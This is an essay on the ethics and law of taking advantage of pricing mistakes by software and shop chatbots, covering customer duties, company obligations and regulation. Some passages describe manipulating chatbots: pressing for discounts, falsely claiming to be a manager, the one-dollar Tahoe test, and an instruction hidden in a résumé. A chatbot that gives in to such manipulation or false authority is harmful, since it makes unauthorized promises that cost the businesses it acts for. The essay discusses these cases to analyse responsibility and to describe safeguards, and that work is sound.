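Around 1990, a twelve-year-old named Bryan Wrzesinski found a valuable baseball card in a shop in Illinois. The label read "1200/". An inexperienced clerk took this to mean $12 and sold him the card. The owner, who had meant $1,200, asked for it back and then sued. After two days of trial, moments before the judge was due to rule, they agreed to auction the card and give the money to charity.

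The law professor Andrew Kull, in *Unilateral Mistake* (1992), compares the boy's purchase with a case in which the owner deliberately prices the card at $12 without knowing its value, like the dealer who sold a famous artist's painting for £50. The boy gains as much either way, but in the actual case the owner never offered the card at $12. Kull grants that the distinction "need not be entirely satisfactory as philosophy" but defends it as practical.

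If an employee mistyped the price, Ben's £10 laptop is like the real baseball card. The case is more complicated if software set the price. A shop that tells its software to undercut rivals by 1% accepts in advance whatever ordinary prices result, as it would accept the decisions of a manager it hired, but it has not accepted £10 for a new laptop. So the first premise is true of prices the owner would reject on sight, but not of prices only a little lower than the owner would like. The same goes for a chatbot with power to give discounts. The shop may be unhappy with a 10% discount, but it chose to let the chatbot decide.

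### Does the customer know?

Ann believed what the chatbot told her about returns, so the argument doesn't apply to her. It probably doesn't apply to Finn either, because he thought a £600 laptop was a good Black Friday deal and only briefly wondered about it.

Ben's case is harder to judge because he is guessing. The boy with the baseball card may have been guessing too. The Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that he knew the card's value, "Or at least suspected." Suspicion can't count for as much as certainty, or nobody could shop at a clearance sale with a clear conscience. But a person who suspects a mistake can usually ask, which takes a minute, and someone who is honestly unsure would want to know. If Ben doesn't ask because he is afraid the shop will tell him, his uncertainty is a poor excuse because he has chosen to stay unsure.

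### Is it unfair to take the gain?

Buyers and sellers profit from each other's ignorance every day, and it is not obvious that this is wrong. Philosophers were arguing about it more than two thousand years ago. In *On Duties* (published in English by Project Gutenberg), the Roman statesman Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. On the way he has passed other grain ships bound for Rhodes, and if he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. Cicero asks whether he may keep quiet and sell at the famine price.

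Cicero gives the arguments of two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon thinks the merchant may keep quiet, provided he tells no lies. The merchant has brought his goods and charges no more than his competitors, so Diogenes asks, "Who is wronged?" He argues that concealing something is different from not mentioning it, and that nobody has to tell other people everything that would be useful to them. His pupil Antipater replies that people are born into a society whose interests they should serve, and that the merchant is hiding from hungry people the news that relief is coming. Diogenes asks whether belonging to such a society abolishes private property. If it does, he says, nobody should sell anything, and the merchant should give his grain away.

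Cicero sides with Antipater. He says that silence alone is not concealment, but that trying to keep people ignorant for your own profit is concealment when it is in their interest to know. He later mentions a case much closer to Ben's, in which a seller mistakes a piece of gold for brass and offers it for one coin when it is worth a thousand. Cicero expects his readers to know by now that he thinks an upright buyer should speak up.

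By that standard Ben plainly does wrong, but the standard is very demanding. Cicero admires Scaevola, who thought the price of a farm was too low and paid 100,000 sesterces extra. Few people today would call a buyer dishonest for paying the asking price. Cicero also notes that if all pretence and concealment count as fraud, very few transactions are free of it.

The case against Ben doesn't need so strict a rule. Diogenes defends the silent trader because the other side has used its own judgement. The Rhodians know what bread is worth to them that day, and they decide to pay. Nobody at the laptop shop judged that £10 was a good price. Kull makes a similar point about contracts. A buyer who knows that the seller doesn't mean the stated price is no closer to a deal than if the seller had refused, and has "no expectation deserving to be protected". (Diogenes might have sided with Ben all the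 same. He also thought that a man who had accidentally accepted a counterfeit coin could knowingly pay a debt with it.)

Modern law is closer to Diogenes than to Cicero on silence about the market. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer had early news that would raise the price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he did not have to share it, though he must not mislead the seller. In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, Anthony Kronman (1978) gives a reason for drawing a line somewhere in between. He argues that the law does and should protect people who stay silent about what they learned through deliberate search, because they would stop searching if they had to give the results away. People who learn the same thing by luck need no such incentive. A mining company that surveys farmland for copper may therefore buy the land without telling the farmer, but a buyer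 who happens to notice a slip in the seller's arithmetic should point it out.

Ben came across the £10 price by chance, so Kronman's principle gives him no right to silence. The reason behind the principle doesn't extend to people who hunt for pricing errors, with alerts or software like Gwen's, even though they search deliberately. Finding copper makes the land more useful to everybody, but finding a typing error before the shop does only moves money from the shop to the finder, and society has no interest in encouraging more of that. Other writers whom Kull cites separate "productive" facts from "redistributive" ones for this reason. The hunter's knowledge becomes productive only if the hunter tells the shop.

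The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* explains that the outcome can be unfair, because the exploiter gains too much or should not gain at all, or the process can be flawed, for example by fraud or manipulation. Often both are true. For Wertheimer, a fair price is what the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation.

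Suppose the shop bought the laptop for £800 and would normally sell it at the market price of £1,000. If Ben pays £10, the shop is £790 worse off than if he had never visited. Philosophers have spent more time on cases where both sides gain, such as a hardware shop that doubles the price of a snow shovel to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who buys a shovel anyway is better off than without it and has agreed to the price. In Ben's case, the shop loses money and hasn't agreed to the price in that way. If a chatbot gave him a 10% discount instead, the shop would still make £100 and the price would be close to the market's, so on Wertheimer's account it is hard to see anything unfair in taking it.

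The encyclopedia's revised entry, *Exploitation* (2001), last updated in 2022, objects that Wertheimer's test asks too much. Knowledge is expensive to acquire, and people may fairly earn money from having more of it than others. Whether they do so fairly depends on how large the gap is and where it came from. This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify Ben's profit, because his advantage is very large and came from someone else's mistake.

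### Does the machine change anything?

If a price label falls off one laptop and sticks to another, a customer who knowingly takes advantage of it is no more innocent because the mistake was an accident with a label. The same is true when software attaches the wrong price. In both cases, the shop owns the laptop and hasn't agreed to sell it at that price.

The machine can make the harm smaller or larger, though. Cashiers sometimes get blamed for a mistake or have to make up the difference, so a customer who takes advantage hurts the cashier as well as the shop. With a faulty pricing program, there may be no cashier to hurt. But a cashier would probably have stopped Cara's order for 40 laptops at £10 each, while the software accepted it. And unlike a cashier's customer, Ben can't tell himself that somebody at the shop saw the price and let the sale go ahead. So the fourth premise is right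 that the machine provides no excuse.

### Five defences

People who take such gains have arguments of their own, and several of them deserve an answer.

One argument in the user's favor is that the company chose automation and saved the wages of the staff who would have caught the error. The encyclopedia's revised entry offers some support for this argument. If people must always hold back when someone else is vulnerable, a person can take reckless gambles and leave others to cover the losses. A shop that gets rid of its staff and relies on its customers' honesty seems to be doing this, because it keeps the savings and expects the public to check its prices for free.

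This shows that the shop brought the risk on itself, but so does a person who leaves a bicycle unlocked, and that doesn't make the bicycle free to take. The savings do support a claim by customers whom automation harms, as a wrong answer about returns might harm Ann. The defence gets stronger if the shop knows about the fault and does nothing. If ten customers report the £10 price and the shop still leaves it up for a month, it begins to look as if the shop has decided to accept the losses, and the first premise is no longer clearly true.

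Another defence is that the customer deceived nobody. Ben told no lies, and the shop freely offered him the price on its own website, so his conduct is better than Eve's. But people can treat others unfairly without lying to them. In the Cambridge School Classics Project's *De Officiis*, Cicero tells of some men who brought a forged will from Greece to Rome and, to make it look credible, named two powerful Romans, Crassus and Hortensius, as heirs alongside themselves. The two suspected forgery but accepted their share, reasoning that they had done nothing wrong themselves. Cicero thinks this excuse fails, because they took an estate that should have gone to the dead man's nephew. Their case is worse than Ben's, since somebody had committed a crime. Cicero also imagines a man who could slip his name into rich people's wills by snapping his fingers. The man would deceive no one in the ordinary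 sense, but Cicero thinks an honest man would not do it, even if nobody could ever find out.

A third defence is that companies routinely profit from *customers'* mistakes. They keep charging people for subscriptions they have forgotten, and some charge a fee to correct a misspelt name on a ticket. In HuffPost, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott describes angry travellers who believe that airlines designed their fares to squeeze passengers and so deserve no mercy when the system fails. On this view, using an airline's mistakes might even be an obligation. Elliott rejects the idea, but the argument has some merit, because holding a company to its mistakes seems to apply the same rule that the company applies to its customers.

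The argument that companies also profit from their customers' mistakes works against some companies, but it proves less than it seems to. A company that won't cancel a customer's mistaken order for 11 laptops can't fairly complain when a customer holds it to its own mistake. Even then, losing the right to complain doesn't make the customer's act fair. The gain also usually goes to the wrong person, since the traveller who gets the absurdly cheap ticket is seldom the one who paid the unfair fee. And one airline's fees give nobody a claim against another airline, let alone against a laptop shop.

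An informal poll suggests that many people who act on this defence don't believe it. Stephen Martin, who taught at the University of Denver's business school, asked his students about buying a mistaken air fare. According to Frommer's *Too Good to Be True*, 90% thought it was unethical, but a majority would do it anyway because they felt that airlines always took advantage of them.

The defence that the loss is trivial is based on consequences. A national chain won't notice £790, while the laptop may make a real difference to Ben. Philosophers call some advantage-taking *harmless parasitism*, as when a driver in thick fog follows the tail lights of the car in front. The driver ahead loses nothing, and nobody objects. It also seems worse to exploit a poor person than a rich one, according to the encyclopedia's revised entry. But in the entry's example, one rich person buys a yacht from another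 at an unfairly low price, and the price is unfair even though neither is in need.

The loss isn't always trivial either, because the same error reaches everyone at once. In the Singapore printer case, the average buyer ordered about five printers, and the seller stood to lose about S$15 million in normal revenue. Most of those buyers could have thought of their own order as small. *Examining the Phenomenon of Error Fares and the Related Juridical Shortfalls* (Cameron, 2022), a thesis on mistaken air fares, describes how quickly an airline's losses can mount. The defence nearly succeeds when a gain costs the owner nothing. For instance, if a faulty program lets someone download an e-book they would never have paid for, that is close to following tail lights.

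Finally, the fact that the price was public is a strong defence for people who believed it, like Finn, but a much weaker one for people who knew it was wrong, like Ben. Customers are allowed to rely on advertised prices because trade would become very slow if they had to check each one. That protects people who do rely on the price, and it is why a shop should think twice before cancelling their orders. Everyone had the same chance to buy, so Ben was fair to other shoppers, but he could still have been unfair to the shop.

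An airline can have a duty to honour a mistaken fare even if customers who know about the mistake shouldn't take advantage of it. After the Israeli airline El Al mistakenly sold return tickets for under $500, a magazine asked Randy Cohen, who used to write the New York Times column "The Ethicist", what should happen. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Cohen thought El Al should offer to honour the tickets and the customers should refuse, because "we are not supposed to exploit someone". His view is coherent, though it may sound impractical. A company owes the duty to stand by its prices to customers who trusted them, and a customer who didn't trust them can decline to hold the company to that duty. The Jewish Journal's *Delta Screwed Up*, an opinion piece on a similar glitch at Delta, asks whether people would think again if the fare were $0. They might, because it would be harder to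 tell themselves that they had paid for the seat, but the airline didn't agree to the low fare any more than it would have agreed to a free one.

### The same defences against a small shop

Suppose the seller is a family business, like the British shop whose customer talked its chatbot into offering a code for 80% off an order worth more than £8,000. Honouring the code would have cost the shop roughly £6,400.

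The claim that the loss is trivial does not hold for a small shop. The complaint that companies exploit their customers usually fails too, since this shop has probably never charged anyone for correcting a name. The argument about automation is also weak. The chatbot covered the hours when the owner was away, so it probably replaced nobody, and a small shop that rents such a tool has little means of testing it. Ignoring a warning would still count against the shop, though less than it would against a chain with its own engineers.

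The customer deceived nobody here either, but that is no better an excuse than it was against a chain. Only the argument that the price was public is as strong as before, and it protects honest buyers, who did not need an excuse.

So most of the arguments in Ben's favour are about whom he took from. That matters, and it is reasonable to think worse of someone who takes £790 from a family than of someone who takes it from a supermarket chain. But if an act looks acceptable only when the victim is large and unpopular, that is a reason to think the victim's size reduces the wrong without removing it.

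### What makes it better or worse

Exploiting a pricing mistake is worse on a larger scale, and not only because more money is involved. Someone who buys one absurdly cheap laptop may be giving in to a moment's temptation, but buying 40 takes planning. The buyer also can't claim to have a use for that many, and is much more likely to do serious damage.

Need can justify what would otherwise be wrong. Cicero imagines a man who receives a cure for dropsy on condition that, once it has worked, he never uses it again. Years later the disease returns, and the giver refuses to release him from his promise. Cicero allows him to use the cure, because the refusal is inhuman and using it does the giver no harm. Suppose an online pharmacy mistakenly lists a £300 medicine at £3, and a patient who can't afford the full price buys one month's supply. The pharmacy loses money, so only part of Cicero's reasoning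 applies, but it would take a very strict person to condemn the patient. She ought to pay the difference later if she can. Need seldom justifies buying a mispriced laptop, since most people who need one can find a cheaper one or borrow one.

It matters morally who bears the loss, and it is not always the system's owner. An employee may lose a bonus, and a small firm's owner may lose a month's income. When the system divides up something limited, other users lose out. Hana, the job applicant, would therefore act more wrongly by hiding an instruction in her résumé than by exploiting a harmless fault in the company's website.

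How the customer found the error also matters. Someone who goes looking for errors has already decided to exploit them, while a person who finds one by accident still faces an awkward choice. Searching usually gives a person some right to what they find, as it does for the mining company, but here it weakens the customer's claim.

A customer who causes the error is more to blame than one who only notices it. Dev caused the 80% discount, whereas the price Ben found was already wrong.

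### Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve

Ann did nothing wrong, and she may insist on the 90 days the chatbot promised her. She bought the laptop partly because of that answer, so holding the shop to it gives her only what she thought she was paying for. If the shop were tiny and she would have bought the laptop anyway, it would be generous of her to settle for the real limit of 30 days, as Scaevola was generous in paying extra for his farm, but she wouldn't owe the shop that.

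Ben did something wrong by relying on the shop not to notice its mistake, but it was fairly minor. He took one laptop, he hadn't gone looking for the mistake, and he can put things right by sending the laptop back. He could have avoided the problem by writing to the shop when he ordered to ask whether the price was correct. If somebody there had checked the price and confirmed it, he could have kept the laptop with a clear conscience.

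Cara has no real defence. She bought 40 laptops for profit, and if each cost the shop £800, it would lose £31,600. Most of the arguments in Ben's defence don't apply to her. She can't claim need, and even a chain would notice the loss. The same loss might well put a small shop out of business.

Dev's case is the one reasonable people still disagree about. His supporters can point out that bargaining has its own morality, in which each side looks after itself. A customer in a street market doesn't ask whether the trader can afford the price. Cicero quotes the Stoic Chrysippus, who compared life to a foot-race in which runners may try as hard as they can to win but must not trip anyone. Dev's supporters would say he kept to that rule, because he told no lies and the chatbot could have kept refusing. They would add that a company that uses a poor negotiator to deal with customers should live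 with the results.

His critics answer that he competed unfairly. They argue that customers may ignore a trader's interests only because the trader is there to protect them. Here nobody was protecting the shop's interests, and a model that often gives in when people insist cannot do so. The two sides disagree about whether a shop that installs a chatbot has accepted it as its representative, mistakes included, or is only using it to give customers information.

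At 80% off, after an hour of refusals, Dev's critics have the better case, because he had every reason to know the shop didn't want the sale. At 10% off, his supporters have the better case. For discounts in between, the answer depends on what people generally expect of shop chatbots, which may change. If haggling with them becomes normal, as it already is in shops that use Nibble, customers will be right to push as hard as they like.

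Eve did wrong as soon as she said she was the manager, whatever discount she got. Cicero describes a similar deception by a banker in Syracuse who wanted to sell a country house. The banker staged a scene for his guest, with a fleet of fishermen pulling in fish outside the window. The guest bought the house at the banker's price and never saw another boat there. A jurist of the time defined fraud as "Pretending one thing and practising another", and it makes little difference whether the one deceived is a rich visitor or a chatbot that acts for a shop. The defence that companies deserve it doesn't help Eve much, since she would need to show that this shop had lied to her.

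### What users owe

Users owe it to a deployer not to lie to its systems for gain. This duty holds however large the company is and however badly it built its chatbot, because the lie is the user's own doing. There may be exceptions, as there are for lying to people. Someone who gives a chatbot a false date of birth to protect their privacy, and gets nothing they weren't entitled to, has done little wrong.

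Users also owe it to the business not to multiply a gain once they know it comes from a mistake. A person who finds that a cash machine pays out too much, or that a code works twice, should stop there. This is a modest demand because the user gives up only further profit, and it applies even to people who think a single lucky purchase is acceptable. Telling friends to hurry before the shop notices also multiplies the gain, as does setting up software to repeat the transaction.

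A user who knew about the mistake should return the gain when the owner asks for it. The owner should pay the postage and give the user a reasonable time. A user who was honest at first may have spent money because of the purchase. Cameron notes that people who buy mistaken air fares often make other purchases that depend on the ticket. It is fair for an honest buyer to refuse to return the gain until the owner has covered such costs.

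A user who learns of the mistake only later is like the man who innocently accepted a counterfeit coin and then found out. Cicero and Antipater held that he may not pass it on, because innocence at the start doesn't excuse what a person does with the knowledge afterwards. This gives Gwen a good reason to email the shop at 7 a.m., although she did nothing wrong at 3 a.m. It also gives Ann a good reason to mention a refund that arrives twice, because the second payment was never part of any bargain. Finn's case is different because he honestly agreed to a believable price. If the shop writes a week later to say that it meant £1,000, he may reasonably reply that he would not have bought the laptop at that price, though a kind person might offer to return it for a refund.

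### Is reporting a duty or a kindness?

Reporting a fault goes beyond leaving other people's property alone, but the blogger Jack Marshall would call it a duty. KSUT's *The Price Is Wrong, and You Know It* (2013) quotes him criticising the excuse "it wasn't my fault", which he names after Paul Hamm, an American gymnast who kept an Olympic gold medal that he had received through a scoring error. Marshall argues that the duty to help someone "arises with the opportunity to do so", whoever caused the problem. Antipater similarly compared a seller who lets a buyer blunder into a bad purchase to someone who won't show a lost traveller the way, an offence the Athenians punished with public curses.

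There are also practical reasons to report the mistake. Sending a message takes a minute, and a software fault repeats until someone fixes it. The user may be the only person who has noticed.

Taken literally, though, Marshall's rule has no limit. People notice mistakes every day, and nobody could report them all. Companies also pay people to find their faults, and some make it so hard to reach a person that a customer would need an hour to report a wrong price. Diogenes had a point when he said he was not obliged to tell people everything they might like to know.

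The best answer is that reporting a fault is usually a kindness but becomes a duty in three situations. The clearest is when the user has gained from the fault or caused it. If Dev has found a way to talk the chatbot into discounts, he has exposed the weakness himself, and keeping it quiet so that he can use it again is part of the same wrong. Reporting is also a duty when the fault could seriously hurt other people, as when a pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous dose. The user then owes the report to the other customers more than to the company. The third situation is when a short message would save somebody from disaster. A passer-by who sees a family shop selling its whole stock at 1% of the price ought to tell the owner, just as they ought to mention that the back door is open. They have no such duty if a large chain has mispriced its biscuits by 10p.

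Reporting a mistake doesn't entitle anyone to keep the goods. A customer who buys a laptop mispriced at £10, tells the shop about the error and then refuses to return the laptop has helped the shop avoid repeating the error, but has still treated it unfairly. The shop might well offer a reward, but that is its decision.

### Testing and telling the world

The argument against Ben doesn't apply to someone who tests a chatbot and takes nothing, because they have received no transfer. When Chris Bakke got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for a dollar, he seems not to have tried to collect the car. His screenshots embarrassed the dealership, but they also warned other businesses and their customers when many people didn't know how easily such chatbots could be talked into such agreements. Kronman's reasoning supports rewarding this kind of discovery because it is useful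 to people besides the discoverer.

Testers can still behave badly. Colin Fraser posed as a manager of the dealership, which would have been wrong if he had wanted the car. His claim is easier to defend as part of a test that he made public and didn't profit from. A chatbot that accepts anyone's claim to be the manager has a fault worth knowing about, and he could not have shown this without making the claim. A test should also burden the owner as little as possible. Hundreds of strangers experimenting on a small shop's chatbot can increase the owner's bill and keep real customers waiting, even if none of them buys anything.

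How a person publicises a fault matters as much as the decision to publicise it. Security researchers usually tell the owner privately, then publish after the owner has had time to fix the fault. A user who finds that a shop's chatbot gives away discount codes could do the same, or could post a screenshot that leaves out the working code. The Reddit post about the mispriced drinks at Coles instead gave thousands of readers the chance to take what Coles had never agreed to sell. The person who posted it may have bought only a pack or two, but bears some responsibility for any purchases that followed.

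## What does a company owe when its AI visibly misbehaves?

A user who knows about a mistake owes the company some restraint, but the company has duties too. It chose the AI system, and only the company can limit what the system can promise, monitor it and switch it off. Some of the company's duties are *law*, which a court or regulator can enforce. Others come from *regulators' guidance*, which is not binding but indicates how the regulator will apply the law. The rest are *good practice*, which a company can ignore without a penalty, though doing so often hurts the company in other ways.

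The CMA's advice on AI agents belongs to the second group. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can itself fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for misleading customers, whether a person or an AI agent misled them (Ashurst's *Free agent?*).

### Before launch

The simplest precaution is to give the chatbot less power. Di Giacomo, in *Is Your Business Liable for What Your AI Chatbot Tells Customers?*, advises US businesses not to let a chatbot issue refunds, promise upgrades or change contracts, and to pass any request involving a transaction to an employee. This is good practice but rather strict. Many businesses want a chatbot so that nobody has to process refunds by hand, and they could reasonably let it issue small refunds and refer large ones to a person.

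A shop that lets its chatbot discuss prices should check them outside the model. Suppose Dev has kept pressing the chatbot for a discount and it is about to offer him the £1,000 laptop for £200. Before he sees the offer, a short program with fixed rules looks up the lowest price the shop allows, say £900, and blocks anything below it. Nothing Dev types can change the limit, because the program doesn't take the conversation as input. The program could miss a discount expressed in words, such as "a fifth of the usual price", so the safest design lets only the program issue quotes and discount codes.

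The British shop had a check of this kind at the checkout, which rejected the 80% code. The shop avoided the loss but still faced a dispute, because the customer already had the code in writing. A check also needs reliable data. The repricing tool that sold £6 items for 67p followed its rules, and only a comparison with an independent figure, such as what the seller had paid for the goods, would have prevented those sales.

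The CMA expects businesses to test AI agents before using them, and to check that an outside supplier has trained its agent to comply with consumer law. This is guidance, but the CMA warns that a business that skips these steps may break the law. Di Giacomo suggests that testers ask questions likely to produce wrong answers. Testers of a shop's chatbot should probably spend an hour pressing it for a discount.

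### Saying that it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told they are dealing with AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The rule covers systems that hold a two-way exchange directly with people, such as shop chatbots. It does not cover repricing software, which works in the background, so a shop need not tell Ben that a program set the £10 price.

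The duty to give notice falls on the provider, not the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company is a provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that commissions a chatbot and gives it the shop's name must therefore make sure the notice appears. If the shop installs another firm's chatbot under that firm's name, the supplier is responsible for the notice. The fine for breaching this duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

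The Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that the Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly, since people who know that chatbots exist don't always recognise one. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" by itself. So the line "Our assistant can make mistakes" under the laptop shop's chat window would not satisfy the article.

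National authorities enforce the rule against most companies. The European Commission's AI Office handles some others, such as those that built both the chatbot and the model behind it. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

The UK has no such statute. The CMA advises businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. It requires an intention to mislead, so it would not apply to a shop that forgot to disclose its bot.

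A notice that customers were talking to a chatbot would probably have helped Zack Giacomelli, who didn't know that BMW Toronto's "Quinn" was one and might otherwise have asked an employee to confirm the offer. But neither such a notice nor a general disclaimer makes customers responsible for the chatbot's ordinary errors. The notice may slightly disadvantage the company, because the experiments on honesty suggest that people are somewhat more willing to profit from a machine's mistake than from a person's. But a company that hid the chatbot for this reason would be misleading its honest customers to protect itself from dishonest ones.

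### While the fault is running

Under the CMA's guidance, a business should have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its AI agent's exchanges with customers, and should act quickly if something goes wrong, especially when the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Regular review matters because errors can go unnoticed. The Singapore printer seller's S$66 price stayed online for five days, and the company found out only because a customer asked. An automatic alert for any price that drops by more than half overnight would have caught the error on the first day.

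A company might worry that monitoring creates evidence against it. If its logs record three absurd discounts in March, it can hardly call another in April unexpected, and it would lose the protection of UNCITRAL's Article 8. But Article 8 depends on what the company could *reasonably* have expected, so a company that never looked at its logs would not be much better off.

Once a company knows that its chatbot is giving a false answer, it should stop the chatbot or at least the faulty part of it. Fullpath did this at the Chevrolet dealership when the exchange about the one-dollar Tahoe spread online. Stopping is close to a legal duty, since a company that continues is knowingly misleading customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws that often let customers sue. Di Giacomo warns that a general disclaimer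 about AI errors does not excuse a company whose chatbot keeps making false statements that customers rely on.

Customers also need a person to turn to, but in most of the EU economy they have no right to one, as LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) explains. Financial services are an exception. Member states had to apply rules from 19 June 2026 that let consumers who buy these services at a distance ask for human intervention where the seller relies on fully automated online processes, though Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* notes that countries have moved at different speeds. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* mentions a similar right in consumer credit. So Ann may be able to insist on a person if the chatbot misinforms her about a loan for the laptop, but not if it misinforms her about returning it.

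A program rejected Hana's job application. The AI Act's rules on human oversight of recruitment software were due to take effect in August 2026, but Houthoff's *AI Act* gives the new date for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, she has to rely on the EU's privacy law.

Letting customers contact a human is therefore good practice for an ordinary shop. It also helps the shop, because a company that nobody can reach has a weak case for blaming customers who don't report its mistakes.

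### Putting it right

Correcting the chatbot helps future customers but not those who have already acted on its answer. A shop usually has the chat logs, so it can find everyone who was told about 90 days of free returns and write to them, much as a manufacturer recalls a faulty kettle. No general rule in the laws discussed here requires this. But the CMA treats accurate answers about prices, products and rights as a legal requirement, and a business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate the people affected. The company can avoid most of this by honouring the answer.

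If the company cancels a sale, it must by law return the customer's money. In Germany, it must also cover any losses an unsuspecting customer suffered by relying on the sale. Elsewhere this is often only good practice, but a customer who did nothing wrong should not lose money because of the company's error.

A company with hundreds of orders at a wrong price can't find out what each buyer was thinking, so the sensible policy is to go by the price. If the laptop was on sale at £600, the shop should honour every order, even where German or Californian law might let it cancel. If the price was £10, it can cancel them all, provided it does so promptly and listens to anyone with an unusual explanation, such as a buyer who asked an employee first and got a yes. This policy will reward a few people who guessed that £600 was a mistake and disappoint a few who thought £10 was the real price, but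 the shop avoids accusing individual customers of dishonesty.

Customers who report a fault deserve protection that the law mostly doesn't give them. The AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel is for people who work with AI providers, and a shop can generally close the account of a customer who reports a faulty chatbot. Closing the account would be unfair and also foolish, because the next person to find a fault would keep quiet. Confiscating unrelated money is a punishment, unlike asking the customer to return a mistaken gain. Paddy Power's term cancels all winnings between an error and the report, which may discourage honesty, since a gambler who hesitated for a day might lose less by saying nothing.

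### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company or other defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument when it analysed the bill in *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It gave Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried and failed, so the law mainly closes off a defence that judges were already unlikely to accept. The committee reasoned that companies take more care when they may have to pay than when they are immune.

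Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might stop companies from presenting any evidence about how their AI had behaved. The final law addresses this by expressly allowing other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Dev sued the laptop shop in California, the shop could not argue that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could still produce the log of the hour he spent arguing. Ann would still have to prove her case. The law refers to AI that "caused a harm", so it is unclear how much the law adds when a customer only wants a court to enforce a promise.

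Congress may limit AB 316, but a shop that merely uses a chatbot would probably still be subject to it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to ArcaMax, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment.

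### Eleven laptops instead of one

Companies that want forgiveness for their systems' mistakes should consider how they treat customers' mistakes. Suppose Ivan wants one laptop, types 11 by accident, and the shop's system accepts the order at once. A human assistant would probably have asked whether he meant to order 11.

Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual like Ivan, who makes an error while dealing with an automated system, avoid the consequences if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When he discovers the error, Ivan must promptly tell the shop that he did not mean to order 11. He must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and he must not have used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms. Arizona's version, on the Legislature's *Effect of change or error* page, closely follows the model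 wording.

According to the official comment, section 10 gives companies a reason to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen. If the shop had shown Ivan a screen with "11 laptops, £11,000" and he had clicked "confirm", the section would not help him, and he would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The section does not help a company whose own system makes the error. Under the comment, the ordinary law of mistake governs system errors unless the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting them. This difference is fair because the shop can add a confirmation screen or a price check to its website, while Ivan can't change the site.

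In the UK, online shoppers can usually cancel a purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so Ivan's typing error would hardly matter. Paddy Power, however, can void its own mistaken bets but doesn't let customers cancel theirs. It has a serious reason for refusing, because customers who could cancel after the race could claim a typing error whenever their horse lost. But a bookmaker has the same incentive to claim an error only when the customer wins. A fairer term would let either side correct an obvious mistake before the race starts, when neither knows who will gain.

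So companies owe customers the leniency they want for themselves, and they should earn it in the ways suggested in section 10. A shop that wants Ben's £10 laptop back should tell him promptly, refund him in full and pay for the postage. Ben's conduct also looks worse by this standard, because his silence denied the shop a chance to correct its mistake, just as the shop's system denied Ivan a chance to correct his.

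### Who should pay for five bad offers?

The case for making companies bear their chatbots' errors is partly about cost. Suppose a shop's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and makes a believable but mistaken offer in five of them, each of which costs the shop £400 to honour. An automatic price check would cost £300 a month. Alternatively, every customer could spend two minutes verifying what the chatbot told them, which would take about 333 hours a month, worth £4,000 at £12 an hour.

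| Approach | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| The shop honours the bad offers | £2,000 |
| The shop runs an automatic price check | £300 |
| Every customer verifies every answer | £4,000 |

If the shop has to honour the offers, it will pay £300 for the check to avoid losing £2,000, and nobody else needs to do anything. Even if the check catches only four of the five mistakes, the shop's total cost is £700. If customers have to bear the loss, the shop has no such reason to buy the check, and cautious customers will spend £4,000 worth of time guarding against £2,000 in losses. The company should therefore usually bear the loss.

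The result doesn't depend on the check being worth buying. A small shop with 500 conversations a month would make one bad offer every four months, at an average cost of £100 a month. The £300 check would be a waste of money for this shop, but verification would cost its customers £200, so it is still cheaper for the shop to honour the occasional bad offer. (When a shop honours an offer, the money also isn't wasted, because the customer gets it. The customers' lost time benefits nobody.)

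A user who already knows about the mistake can deal with it for less than the company can. Ben doesn't have to verify anything, and asking the shop whether £10 is right would take him about a minute, worth 20p. Five such messages would cost £1, far less than the automatic check. Ann was protected because it would be wasteful to make thousands of honest people look for a mistake that few of them would ever meet, but that reason doesn't apply to Ben, who has already found it. Even a customer who only suspects a mistake can find out in two minutes, if the company has given its customers somebody to ask.

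### Does forgiveness make companies careless?

A serious reply is that if people like Ben have to give back their gains, companies will lose less from their mistakes and have less reason to prevent them.

The reply is right in principle, but the effect is usually small. If two of the five customers with bad offers knew about the mistake and gave the money back, the shop would still lose £1,200 on the other three, four times the £300 cost of the check. If four knew and gave it back, the shop would lose £400, still more than the check. In practice it would lose more, because many people don't return money unless they have to, and asking for it takes staff time.

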